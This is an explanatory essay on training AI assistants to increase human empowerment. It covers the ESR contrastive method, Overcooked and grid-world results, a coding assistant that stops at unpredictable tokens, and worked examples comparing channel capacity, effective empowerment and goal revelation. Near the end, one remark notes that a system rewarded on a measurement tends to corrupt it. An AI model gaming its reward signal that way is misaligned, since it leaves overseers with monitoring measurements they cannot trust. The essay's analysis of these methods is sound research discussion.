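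The slip does not affect the algorithm in the 2024 paper, which estimates an average. It does affect how to read the paper's claim that effective empowerment is the size of the set of futures within the person's reach and grows when an assistant moves an obstacle out of the way. That claim describes capacity. If the person never takes the newly cleared path, their average does not change, and neither does their score.

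### Learning the score from examples

Even the average is hard to compute directly, because the formula needs the probability of each later state, and nobody can tabulate those when a state is an image of a kitchen. The algorithm in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), avoids the problem by learning only the ratio inside the logarithm.

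The person and the assistant first act together for a while, and the algorithm stores the states they passed through and the actions they took. Three neural networks then learn to turn parts of this record into lists of numbers, or vectors:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) describes a moment by the state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, a_R) describes the same moment without the person's action.
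- ψ(s⁺) describes a later state.

During training, the algorithm draws a batch of moments from the record, each paired with a state that followed it, and shuffles the later states to create mismatched pairs. The first contrastive loss raises the inner product of φ and ψ (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) for true pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. The second loss does the same for φ′ and ψ, but φ′ doesn't receive the person's action as input.

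With enough training, the inner products settle at particular values. For a later state g,

φ · ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g) ] − log C₁

φ′ · ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, a_R) / P(g) ] − log C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and P(g) is how common the state g is overall. Subtracting the second from the first removes P(g) and leaves

r = (φ − φ′) · ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g | s, a_R) ] + a constant

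This is the assistant's reward. It is high when knowing the person's action makes what followed much easier to predict. The constant shifts the estimate of empowerment by a fixed amount, but the researchers note that it does not change which assistant is best. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the assistant to maximise this reward over time. The improved assistant then acts with the person again, and the cycle repeats.

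Suppose the person at the panel with eight working buttons presses the kitchen button nine times in ten and the study button one time in ten. Leaving out the constant, the assistant's reward is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits for a kitchen press and log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits for a study press. The average is 0.47 bits, which is the entropy of the person's choices. The reward is highest when the person does something unusual that has a distinctive result.

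ESR doesn't need a simulator, a list of possible goals or a formula for the human policy. However, both φ and φ′ include the assistant's action, so its reward measures how much information the person's action gives about the future when the assistant's action is already known, whereas the definition of effective empowerment does not condition on the assistant's action. The paper's derivation drops that action, but the two quantities can differ when the assistant randomises. Suppose the person presses the kitchen and study buttons equally often, and at each press the assistant either swaps the two wires or leaves them alone, with equal probability. The person can't choose a room, so their effective empowerment is zero. But the room can be predicted perfectly from the press and whether the wires were swapped, so ESR's reward averages 1 bit.

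When the researchers left the assistant's action out of the networks in the grid world, learning became noticeably worse, especially with many blocks. They suggest that including the action makes the matching test less noisy. They also tried to remove the noise from using a single sampled later state in each reward by assuming that the vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution, but this worked less well in practice.

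### The grid and the kitchen

The researchers first tested ESR in AvE's grid world, with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks, and averaged the learning curves over 20 runs. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than AvE but ended up about equally good. With more blocks, ESR earned much higher rewards, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. An assistant that inferred the goal and one that inferred the reward also failed on all but the easiest version.

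ESR can work even when a person heads straight for a goal, because their moves are predictable only to somebody who knows the goal. In the original benchmark, the goal varied from trial to trial and the assistant could not see it, so the person could make different moves from the same starting position, which gave ESR something to measure. During training, the estimated mutual information soon became positive and stayed so. The learned score was higher when the person could reach the goal than when blocks trapped them.

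The second test was Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes, and the assistant learned from images of the kitchen. The simulated person came from earlier work on the Boltzmann policy distribution and had learned by behavioural cloning, which means copying recorded play. The researchers report these rewards:

| Kitchen layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
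|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

ESR earned the highest reward in every layout, 21% to 40% more than the random assistant. AvE earned less than the random assistant in all three, though the difference in Coordination Ring was well within the margin of error. In Cramped Room, AvE earned 5 points and the random assistant earned 69. The random assistant probably does so well because the simulated cook can do a good deal alone. The table doesn't include an assistant trained on the game's own reward, so it is hard to say how close ESR comes to the best possible help.

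In one Coordination Ring episode, the ESR assistant waited for the person to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. The researchers explain that the assistant follows the person's lead because this gives the person's actions more effect. That is a plausible reading of a single example. The episode also shows how the objective can differ from serving food quickly.

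The AvE column cannot show that effective empowerment is a better objective than channel capacity, because AvE was maximising the variance proxy and not capacity. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes AvE this way.

ESR and AvE also differ in how they learn, how far ahead they look and whether they use the person's behaviour at all, so any of these could explain the gap. A fair test would keep ESR's networks and change only the person's actions in the calculation, replacing those they took with those that would achieve capacity. That would be difficult in Overcooked. Ji and colleagues know of no earlier method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in continuous settings with many dimensions, and they say most successful large-scale work maximises effective empowerment or something close to it.

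The evidence about people is even weaker. The ESR experiments used only simulated people, and the researchers acknowledge that real people may behave differently. A simulated cook trained to imitate recorded play varies its moves as the recorded players did, which suits a measure that depends on variety. But it does not settle into a routine over an evening or get frustrated with its helper, as a real person might.

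ESR would also be awkward to train with a real person, because the assistant learns by trial and error and the person would have to put up with the errors. Each run took five to ten hours, even with a fast simulated kitchen. Du and colleagues faced the same difficulty with Lunar Lander, and trained each copilot for 500 games with a simulated pilot before it adapted to a participant over 50 games. Similar pretraining might work for ESR, but the learned vectors would at first describe the simulated person's influence.

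## A language model as the model of the person: coding assistants

ESR's need for trial and error would matter less if an assistant could learn from a record of what people have already done. Ellis and colleagues train coding assistants this way, on finished programs. Their assistant suggests continuations while a programmer types. In their formal setup, the state is the text of the program so far, and the assistant acts by suggesting text to add. The programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion and then types something of their own, and this repeats until they declare the program finished.

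Programmers often accept a large block of suggested code and then have the annoyance of repairing the part that rests on a wrong guess. To avoid this, Ellis and colleagues want the assistant to write only what the programmer would predictably have written, and to stop where the programmer's choice begins to matter. At the panel, someone who always presses the kitchen button has no effective empowerment at that moment, so the assistant may as well press it for them and let them move on to a choice they don't always make the same way.

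### The stopping rule

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word, part of a word or symbol), given the text before it. To make a training example, the algorithm takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and keeps the longest continuation of i tokens that satisfies

−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η

Here π̂ is the probability that the language model assigns to the tokens the programmer wrote, and η is a threshold the designer picks. The left side is the continuation's surprise in bits, which grows with every unexpected token, so the condition requires the whole continuation to have a probability above 2^(−η). The researchers then train the assistant to produce that continuation and stop. They assume the programmer would have accepted the continuation because the programmer wrote it, so they need no ratings or records of accepted suggestions.

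Suppose a programmer typed "for" and went on to write a loop that repeats n times. The probabilities here are invented:

| Next text | Probability | Total surprise so far |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |
| in | 0.99 | 0.09 bits |
| range | 0.93 | 0.19 bits |
| ( | 0.99 | 0.21 bits |
| n | 0.60 | 0.94 bits |
| ): | 0.98 | 0.97 bits |
| first word inside the loop | 0.20 | 3.30 bits |
| second word inside the loop | 0.50 | 4.30 bits |

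Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 with simulated programmers and η = 4 with real ones, which correspond to probabilities of 80% and 6%. At η = 0.32, the training text ends at the opening bracket, just before the programmer decides how often the loop repeats. At η = 4, it includes that decision and the first word inside the loop, to which the model gave a probability of 20%. The higher threshold allows three successive choices between two equally likely options. The lower one can cut off routine text because small surprises add up. For example, 23 tokens with a probability of 99% each exceed it.

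### From influence to predictability

The rule comes from a simplified form of effective empowerment that looks only at the next state (γ = 0). If A is the token the person types and S′ is the text that results,

I(A; S′ | s) ≤ H(A | s) ≈ −log₂ π̂(a | s)

As before, the person's influence cannot exceed the uncertainty about what they will do. The approximation uses the language model's predictions in place of the person's habits, and the one token the person typed in place of an average over everything they might type. Ellis and colleagues call this rough but say it works well in practice.

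The two sides of the inequality are equal here, because the new text always shows which token the person typed. Every difference in the text therefore counts as influence, including the name of a variable.

Using a single token's surprise in place of the average does more damage. Suppose 85% of programmers start counting from 0 at some point and 15% start from 1. The entropy of that choice is 0.61 bits, so a rule based on entropy would stop there at η = 0.32. But the surprise of the usual option is only 0.23 bits, so the training text can continue past the choice whenever the programmer took that option. Most of the training examples then teach the assistant to make the choice itself.

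Unlike ESR, the training also doesn't maximise anyone's influence over time. It teaches the assistant to write the parts of the text where the person's choices would have little influence, and the researchers argue that the person will then reach the important choices sooner.

### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues took 4,138 training problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The method is meant to learn from text that people wrote, but in these experiments Gemma-3-27B-it, a language model from Google, wrote the solutions. The researchers kept all of them, including incorrect ones. Three smaller models served as assistants, and each assistant's untrained version supplied the probabilities for the stopping rule. That version saw only the code written so far, not the problem.

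Gemma also played the programmer in the tests, on 554 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. On each of up to 50 rounds it judged a suggestion and then added up to 10 tokens. The researchers compared their assistant with untrained versions, some with a cap on length, and with versions that had learned to imitate the next 10, the next 20 or a random number of tokens. In a second set of tests, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, wrote the training solutions and played the programmer. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the best of the other assistants in each case:

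| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | With stopping rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% (imitates 10 tokens) |
| Gemma | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% (imitates 20 tokens) |
| Gemma | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% (imitates 10 tokens) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% (untrained, 10 tokens) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% (untrained, no cap) |
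| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% (untrained, 10 tokens) |

The stopping rule did better in every comparison, though its lead in the fourth row is about the size of the standard error. The comparison with the imitators is the most informative, because they learned from the same programs as the assistant with the stopping rule and differed only in where they stopped. Stopping based on predictability clearly worked better than stopping at a fixed or random length.

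It is harder to say how much the assistant helped. The results don't include the simulated programmer working alone, and the programmer could not change code already in the file, so it could not undo a bad suggestion. An assistant could do well in this setup by interfering less. The 2025 abstract also claims an average gain of 192% over an imitation baseline, but the full results do not support this. Gains over the 20-token imitator range from 31% to 191% and average 107%. Ellis and colleagues left the claim out of the abstract for the 2026 conference version.

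Acceptance was a poor guide to success. With the Llama programmer, untrained assistants capped at 10 tokens had 54% to 60% of their suggestions accepted, against 32% to 49% for the assistants with the stopping rule, yet fewer problems ended in a correct program. The researchers therefore added a discounted pass rate, which gives a correct solution a score of

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

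and an incorrect one zero. A programmer who reads 500 suggested tokens and writes 300 to reach a correct program scores 0.82. The stopping rule came first on this measure in all six comparisons.

### Eighteen people

The double-blind study with people had 18 participants. Each worked on one of two Python problems, either moving a player around a grid with lava squares or reproducing what someone types on a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes on it alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with the stopping rule at η = 4, and the other was the same model without that training, with suggestions capped at 20 tokens. The researchers picked both after a pilot in which participants tended to prefer them.

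| | Stopping rule | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference (p = 0.015) corresponds to 14 of 18 people. The p-value matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give 0.03. The difference in relevance could easily be chance (p = 0.240). The 31% higher acceptance rate has p = 0.0002, about what one gets by treating the nearly 10,000 suggestions as independent, although they came from 18 people. Participants accepted fewer suggestions in total from the preferred assistant, about 17 each, compared with 21 from the other.

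The 18 participants also deleted 26% fewer characters per suggestion they accepted from the trained assistant (p = 0.012), and 17 of them ranked it as the assistant whose work they deleted less often. But its suggestions were 47% shorter. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted a larger share of the text they accepted from the trained assistant (22%) than from the other (16%).

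These results are good evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less and writes less at a time. They are weaker evidence about the stopping rule, because the trained assistant also differed in having practised on thousands of competition solutions, and the study had no imitator that stopped at a fixed length. The rule was also loose at η = 4. The paper does not report how many participants solved their problem. Everyone had already worked on the problem for 25 minutes before an assistant appeared. By then they may have known what they wanted to write, which makes an unwanted suggestion easier to spot.

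### Predictable, wanted and unimportant

The method assumes that the person wants predictable text and doesn't need to think about it, which can be false. A programmer may nearly always leave files readable by everyone, but the assistant should stop and ask when a file contains passwords. Conversely, a variable's name is hard to predict but often unimportant.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested a closely related idea on 30 programmers. They gave the programmers code completions that contained errors, and highlighted either the tokens the language model had given the lowest probability or those that other programmers had been most likely to change. Highlighting the tokens others were likely to change led to faster work and better-targeted edits, while highlighting low-probability tokens was no better than no highlighting. In one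 example, the error was a 1 that should have been −1, but the low-probability highlight fell on the function's name, which was correct.

This is indirect evidence against the stopping rule, because Vasconcelos and colleagues marked doubtful tokens in text a model had written, whereas the rule measures surprise in a finished program. Predicting edits was also easy for their edit model, because it was based on people working on the same three tasks. They cite earlier work in which a model's probabilities predicted which suggestions programmers would accept. Still, their result suggests that a record of what people change would be better for identifying the important choices than a record of what they usually write.

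### Whose habits does the model predict?

The general language model also stands in for the programmer's own human policy. In a lay summary, Ellis and colleagues describe the training text as what the model "is confident every human would write". That is the wrong standard for someone whose habits differ from most people's. If a programmer always counts from 1 where 85% of others count from 0, the real uncertainty about their choice is zero, but its surprisal under the model is 2.74 bits every time. The assistant then either stops before a step that is routine for them or takes the more common option and has to be corrected.

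On average, a poor model of the person overstates their uncertainty. Averaged over what the person might type, the surprise under the model equals the person's own entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's distribution and the model's, which cannot be negative. The rule therefore stops too early more often than too late. That is the safer mistake, but an unusual programmer gets less help.

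*Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (2025) measured how much code completion improves when a model is trained further on one developer's own code. Exact predictions improved for 76 of 100 developers of Apache software, and the improvement was statistically significant for 33 of them. The average improvement was 5.37% but the median was only 2%, so a general model was a nearly adequate stand-in for most of these developers and a poor one for a few. Some of the gain came from repetitive code particular to a project, which a predictive assistant ought to write.

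The same question is more serious for simulated programmers. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of work showing that language models trained to follow instructions simulate users poorly, because their writing is too predictable, cooperative and well organised. The predictability is a particular problem here because the method works by prediction. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found that the simulators gave more uniformly positive feedback, and that more capable models were not reliably more faithful. Both papers study conversations rather than code, but the coding results show a similar gap. Gemma accepted 67% of suggestions from the trained Llama assistant, while real people accepted 8%. Part of the difference comes from the lower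 threshold and from Gemma's instructions, which told it not to reject a suggestion for being minor or short.

### Imitation that knows when to stop

Ellis and colleagues write that their assistance does not try to infer the human's goal. Yet the assistant's instructions ask it to "infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be", and it learns by copying what a programmer wrote. The predictor has to deal with goals too, at least implicitly. Its probability for the next token is an average over the programs that the person might be writing:

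π̂(next | text) = Σ P(goal | text) · π̂(next | text, goal), summed over goals

The probability stays high while the likely programs all continue in the same way, and the training text ends where they diverge and the probability falls. In the lava problem, nearly any solution starts by reading in the grid, so an assistant can write that line without knowing how the programmer plans to store the player's position.

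The method is therefore a cautious form of inferring intentions. Unlike full goal inference, it never has to settle on one goal, and it does not finish the task based on a guess. But like effective empowerment, it takes habits as a guide to what people want, so it treats a mistake common in the programs the model was trained on like any other predictable text.

### Acceptance, preference and skill

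An accepted suggestion may save the person from typing what they had already decided, or it may replace a decision they would have made differently. The acceptance rate counts both the same, so it cannot measure influence. The researchers also did not estimate the participants' empowerment with and without the assistant. Deletions are more informative because they show some of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong, though not those in which the person kept the assistant's choice.

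How often programmers accept an assistant's suggestions isn't a reliable guide to how well they perform. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 programmers solve short tasks with one of several assistants or none. People accepted 5% of suggestions from the larger of two CodeLlama models and 9% from the smaller. Those with the larger model took 64 seconds less per task than people working unaided, who averaged 400 seconds, while those with the smaller one took 10 seconds more. The acceptance gap (p = 0.19) and the time saving (p = 0.12) are both uncertain, but in general acceptance followed how helpful people found the assistant, not how well they worked. Programmers also often accept a suggestion just to see it formatted, and then delete it. Accepted code from the larger model stayed in the file longer, which is consistent with the time saving.

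People can also prefer help that leaves them with less influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Most of the risk was in personal matters such as relationships, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to code. But it shows that a 78% preference is compatible with either more influence or less.

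Someone can lose a skill without losing influence, so skill is a separate question. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. Learners, though, may most need to practise writing the text that a language model can easily predict, such as a beginner's first loop. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 0.89 on a coding assessment, compared with 0.69 for students without it. But only 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 85% of those without it.

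Randomised trials reviewed in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found mixed effects on learning. Shen and Tamkin found that engineers who learned a new software library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, whereas Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, with most of the gain still present a week later. In both trials, people who used the assistant to understand the material retained more than those who had it do the work, but participants chose how to use it, so this difference may not be causal.

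The only evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower skill growth among users who were not on the rosters of two major programming contests, but not among those who were. Weaker programmers may simply rely on AI more. An assistant that stops at the important choices might do less harm than the ones these people used, or it might take away the easy practice that beginners learn from. Two fifteen-minute sessions cannot show which, but testing how well people program without the assistant some weeks later could.

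## Where the two measures rank assistants differently

Ellis and colleagues describe effective empowerment as a tractable alternative to channel capacity. Using it instead does no harm if both measures rank the same assistant higher, even when their values are far apart. An assistant comparing two plans only needs to know which one scores higher, so the gap between the measures can change its choice only if the gap differs between the plans. A formula for the gap shows when that happens.

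### What makes up the gap

Suppose the person takes a single action. As before, ρ_a is the distribution over later states after action a, and ρ is the average of these distributions under the person's habits. Let C be the capacity, and let r* be the average distribution that results when somebody acts in a way that achieves C. Beigi (2016), in *On the Optimality of Time Division for Broadcast Channels*, proves that r* is unique even when several ways of acting reach capacity. For example, if two buttons open the same room, an ideal user can divide their presses between the two in any proportion without changing how often the room opens.

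The derivation compares each ρ_a with r* instead of with ρ. For any later state,

log₂(ρ_a / r*) = log₂(ρ_a / ρ) + log₂(ρ / r*)

and averaging over the person's actions and what follows from them gives

Σ π_H(a | s) · D(ρ_a ‖ r*) = I(A_H; S′ | s) + D(ρ ‖ r*)

Information theorists sometimes call this relation the golden formula, as Yang, Collins and colleagues (2017) mention in *Beta-Beta Bounds*. Subtracting the person's mutual information from C then leaves

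C − I(A_H; S′ | s) = D(ρ ‖ r*) + Σ π_H(a | s) · [C − D(ρ_a ‖ r*)]

The divergence D(ρ ‖ r*) measures how much the person's outcomes differ from an ideal user's, whether the person ends up in different places or in the same places in different proportions. The sum is a penalty for actions that an ideal user would avoid. Neither can be negative, because a divergence is never negative and no action's divergence from r* can exceed C. A proof in *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (2026) explains why C is the limit. If an action's divergence did exceed C, an ideal user could take that action slightly more often and score above the maximum. Beigi also shows that every action an ideal user takes has a divergence of exactly C, so a person who takes only those actions incurs no penalty.

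A panel with three buttons shows the penalty without any mismatch. One button opens the kitchen, another opens the study, and a "surprise me" button opens one of the two at random. The capacity is 1 bit, and an ideal user never presses "surprise me". Suppose someone presses it 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. They end up in each room half the time, as an ideal user would, so there is no mismatch. But the "surprise me" button has a divergence of zero from r*, which is 1 bit below capacity, so the penalty is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits and the person's effective empowerment is 0.6 bits.

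An agent that pursues its own empowerment can shrink the gap by acting differently, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes training a policy to do so. An assistant changes the channel instead, and each change shifts C, r* and the person's own score at once, by different amounts.

### A person who uses two buttons

This invented example again uses the panel with eight buttons and a person who presses only the kitchen and study buttons, equally often. Two assistants maintain the panel. The example's figures are calculated from the definitions.

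Assistant X leaves a fault in the two buttons the person uses, so that one press in ten opens the room that belongs to the other button, but it keeps the remaining six working perfectly. Assistant Y repairs the two buttons the person uses and lets the other six stop working, so that pressing any of those six leaves the person in the hallway.

X's faulty pair has a capacity of 0.53 bits by itself, equivalent to 2^0.53 = 1.44 perfectly distinct outcomes. The six reliable buttons add six more, so X's capacity is log₂ 7.44 = 2.90 bits. Y's panel has three distinct outcomes (kitchen, study and hallway), so its capacity is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

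| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 2.90 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 0.53 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Gap | 2.37 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Presses that open the room the person chose | 90% | 100% |

Capacity favours X by 1.31 bits, but effective empowerment favours Y by 0.47 bits, because the gap between the two measures is 1.78 bits larger for X. The gap consists entirely of mismatch in both cases, since an ideal user would press the kitchen and study buttons too. With X's panel, an ideal user would be in the kitchen about 10% of the time, but this person is there half the time.

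For a person who will never use the other six buttons, Y is plainly better. X gives them the wrong room on one press in ten, with no benefit to make up for it. Capacity is barely sensitive to this fault. Even if X let the two buttons deteriorate until they opened the kitchen or the study at random, capacity would fall only from 2.90 to 2.81 bits.

For a person who would learn the other buttons, X is better. If they came to want all eight rooms equally often, X's panel would open the right one 97.5% of the time and Y's 25% of the time. Effective empowerment would rank X above Y, as capacity does, only after the person had changed their habits, with 2.88 bits for X and 1.06 for Y.

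If some share of the presses is spread evenly over the other six buttons, X opens the chosen room more often than Y once that share passes 9%, but effective empowerment doesn't favour X until the share passes 15%. This is because a little noise greatly reduces mutual information. A fault that misdirects a tenth of the presses removes nearly half of the person's measured influence over the kitchen and the study.

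An assistant that learns from a record of this person's behaviour would estimate a share of zero and choose Y. With Y's panel in place, if the person tries a third button out of curiosity, it leads to an empty hallway, so they have no reason to try it again and the record continues to support Y. An assistant that maximises capacity would have kept the buttons working, though the person may never press them. Which error is worse depends on how likely the person is to learn to use them, and neither measure includes that probability.

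Both measures can also misrank panels for a person who knows every button. Ji and colleagues compare a place from which an agent can reach two destinations reliably with one from which it can reach three less reliably. Capacity is higher at the first place, but an agent that doesn't yet know which destination will be rewarding does better at the second. Similarly, suppose one panel opens the kitchen or the study without fail, and another has buttons for the kitchen, the study and the library, each with an 80% chance of opening the right room and a 10% chance of opening each of the others. The capacities are 1 bit and 0.66 bits, but a person equally likely to want any of the three rooms gets the one they want 67% of the time with the reliable panel and 80% of the time with the faulty one. Effective empowerment also ranks the reliable panel higher, by 0.92 bits to 0.66, if the person presses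 its kitchen button whenever they want the library.

Ji and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. In a world with finitely many states, and with rewards drawn at random without favouring any state, more empowerment raises a lower bound on the reward an agent can collect once it learns what the reward is. But a lower bound does not show which of two states lets the agent collect more reward, and the guarantee no longer holds when some states are more likely to matter than others.

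### Between attainment and capacity

To say whether bits of influence help a person, one has to bring in what the person might want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do this in a preprint dated November 2026. The person holds one of N candidate goals, all equally likely as far as an observer knows, and has a way of acting for each. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the hidden goal G and the course of events ξ:

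I(G; ξ | s) = H(G | s) − H(G | ξ, s)

It measures how much an observer who watches events unfold would learn about which goal the person had. The most it can be is log₂ N. The main theorem puts it in a chain:

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ channel capacity

Realised influence is the directed information from the person's actions to the course of events, computed with their behaviour averaged over the candidate goals. In a single step, it equals effective empowerment.

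Realised influence cannot exceed capacity, for the same reason that effective empowerment cannot. Goal revelation cannot exceed realised influence because the goal affects events only through what the person does, so events cannot carry more information about the goal than they carry about the actions. (The proof needs directed information, and a result of Massey's on channels with feedback, because the person also reacts to events.)

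The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses the goal by looking at which one came about. If people usually attain their goals, the guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts a low rate of wrong guesses into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. When the person attains the goal with probability c, averaged over the candidates, the floor in its simplest form is

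B = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) · log₂(N − 1)

where h(c) is the entropy of success against failure, and B is zero whenever c is no better than a random guess. In the general form, B rises with individual power, Heitzig and Potham's aggregate of how well the person would attain each goal. The floor also requires that no course of events satisfies two goals at once and that none is satisfied at the start.

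The two assistants' panels make the chain concrete. This time the person knows all eight buttons and is equally likely to want any room.

| | Floor | Goal revelation | Realised influence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 2.76 bits | 2.88 bits | 2.88 bits | 2.90 bits |
| Assistant Y | 0.08 bits | 1.06 bits | 1.06 bits | 1.58 bits |

With Y's panel, the floor is close to zero while revelation is above 1 bit. A person who presses a dead button reveals that they wanted one of the six other rooms, even though they stay in the hallway.

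Goal revelation and realised influence are equal in both rows because this person always does the same thing for the same goal. They differ when behaviour is partly random, and goal revelation then corrects a fault of effective empowerment, which counts mistakes as influence. Boltzmann-rational people who all want the kitchen scored 1.55 bits of effective empowerment at β = 3, entirely because of their mistakes. If they are instead equally likely to want any of the eight rooms, their realised influence is 3 bits, made up of the same 1.55 bits of randomness and 1.45 bits of revelation. Revelation rises to 2.61 bits at β = 5. It is zero at β = 0, where people press at random, and 3 bits for someone who chooses a room each day and never errs, although effective empowerment gave these two cases the same score.

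Revelation falls short of log₂ N when several goals lead to the same behaviour or different behaviours lead to the same events. A person with a perfect panel who knows only the kitchen and study buttons, and does nothing when they want any of the other six rooms, has a revelation of 1.06 bits. Labelling the buttons would raise it to 3 bits without changing the capacity.

The preprint discloses that Claude, a language model, did the derivations and wrote the code and much of the text under one author's direction. But the chain combines well-known inequalities, and the counterexamples are small enough to check by hand.

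### A board of switches

None of the steps in the chain holds in reverse. A high capacity guarantees nothing about revelation, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with an example. A person stands in a hub between four rooms, each a possible goal, beside a board with seven on/off switches. The person has three steps, and the assistant can enable either the doors or the switches.

With the switches enabled, the person has eight distinguishable options at each step: flip one of the seven, or wait. Over three steps, that gives 8³ = 512 possible sequences of events and a capacity of 9 bits. With the doors enabled, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or wait throughout, which gives 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised capacity would enable the switches and leave every door shut. The person would then have no chance of reaching any goal, whereas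 with the doors enabled they would be certain to reach it. Adding switches or steps can widen the capacity gap without limit.

The outcome does not depend on the score counting routes and timing as well as final results. Even if it counted only final states, three steps could produce 64 arrangements of the switches (6 bits) and five positions for the person (2.32 bits).

Effective empowerment gets this case right if the person pursues rooms. They keep trying the doors, which have no effect while the board is live, so they score 0 bits with the switches and 2 bits with the doors. Effective empowerment would get the case wrong for a person who passed the time flipping switches at random, who could score all 9 bits.

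A designer could avoid the problem by leaving the switches out of the recorded state, and both measures would then favour the doors. But the designer would have to know in advance that nobody cares about the switches, which is knowledge about goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the situation is common, because people care about a few coarse features of the world, such as whether a room is clean, not the position of each speck of dust. That makes the bias in capacity plausible in rich environments. The board is an extreme example, because the assistant must choose between everything the person wants and everything they don't.

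### Crossed wires

High revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. In another example, there are two possible goals, and the interface delivers the intended one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. Revelation is 0.9 bits. Suppose the interface is changed so that pursuing either goal delivers the other one 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap learns as much as before, so revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

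Neither capacity nor effective empowerment measures whether the person ends up in the room they chose. If assistant X's fault swapped the kitchen and the study nine times in ten instead of one time in ten, the person would usually be in the wrong room, but X's capacity would still be 2.90 bits and its effective empowerment 0.53 bits.

People can learn that the wires are crossed and press the other button, but the construction assumes that they don't. Reddy, Levine and Dragan had already encountered the same problem with shuffled keyboard controls in their 2022 work on interfaces, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues discuss. They added a term to the objective that relies on people giving noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. This works only to the extent that people's commands do become noisier, so it would miss a person who consistently presses the wrong button.

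A record of goals and outcomes would expose crossed wires directly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second floor on revelation for this purpose, which also covers goals that overlap:

I(G; ξ | s) ≥ p · log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) · log₂[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

Here p is how often the person's goal comes about and q is how often a goal picked at random would have come about anyway. With the wires crossed, p is 0 and q is 0.45, which gives a floor of 0.86 bits. That looks reassuring, but p is below q, so pursuing a goal makes it less likely to come about. Computing p also requires knowing which goal the person was pursuing in each session, which is the information empowerment-based assistance was meant to do without. The second floor is recommended for monitoring deployed systems but not for training them, because a system rewarded on a measurement tends to corrupt it.

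### How often the rankings differ

Counterexamples show that the two measures can rank assistants differently, but not how often they do. The simulation of 50,000 one-step situations gives a partial answer. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues divided the situations into 1,000 groups of 50 and checked which situation each score ranked first in each group. Because the simulated person always took the same action for a given goal, goal revelation here equals effective empowerment with behaviour averaged over goals, so the simulation compares the two main measures.

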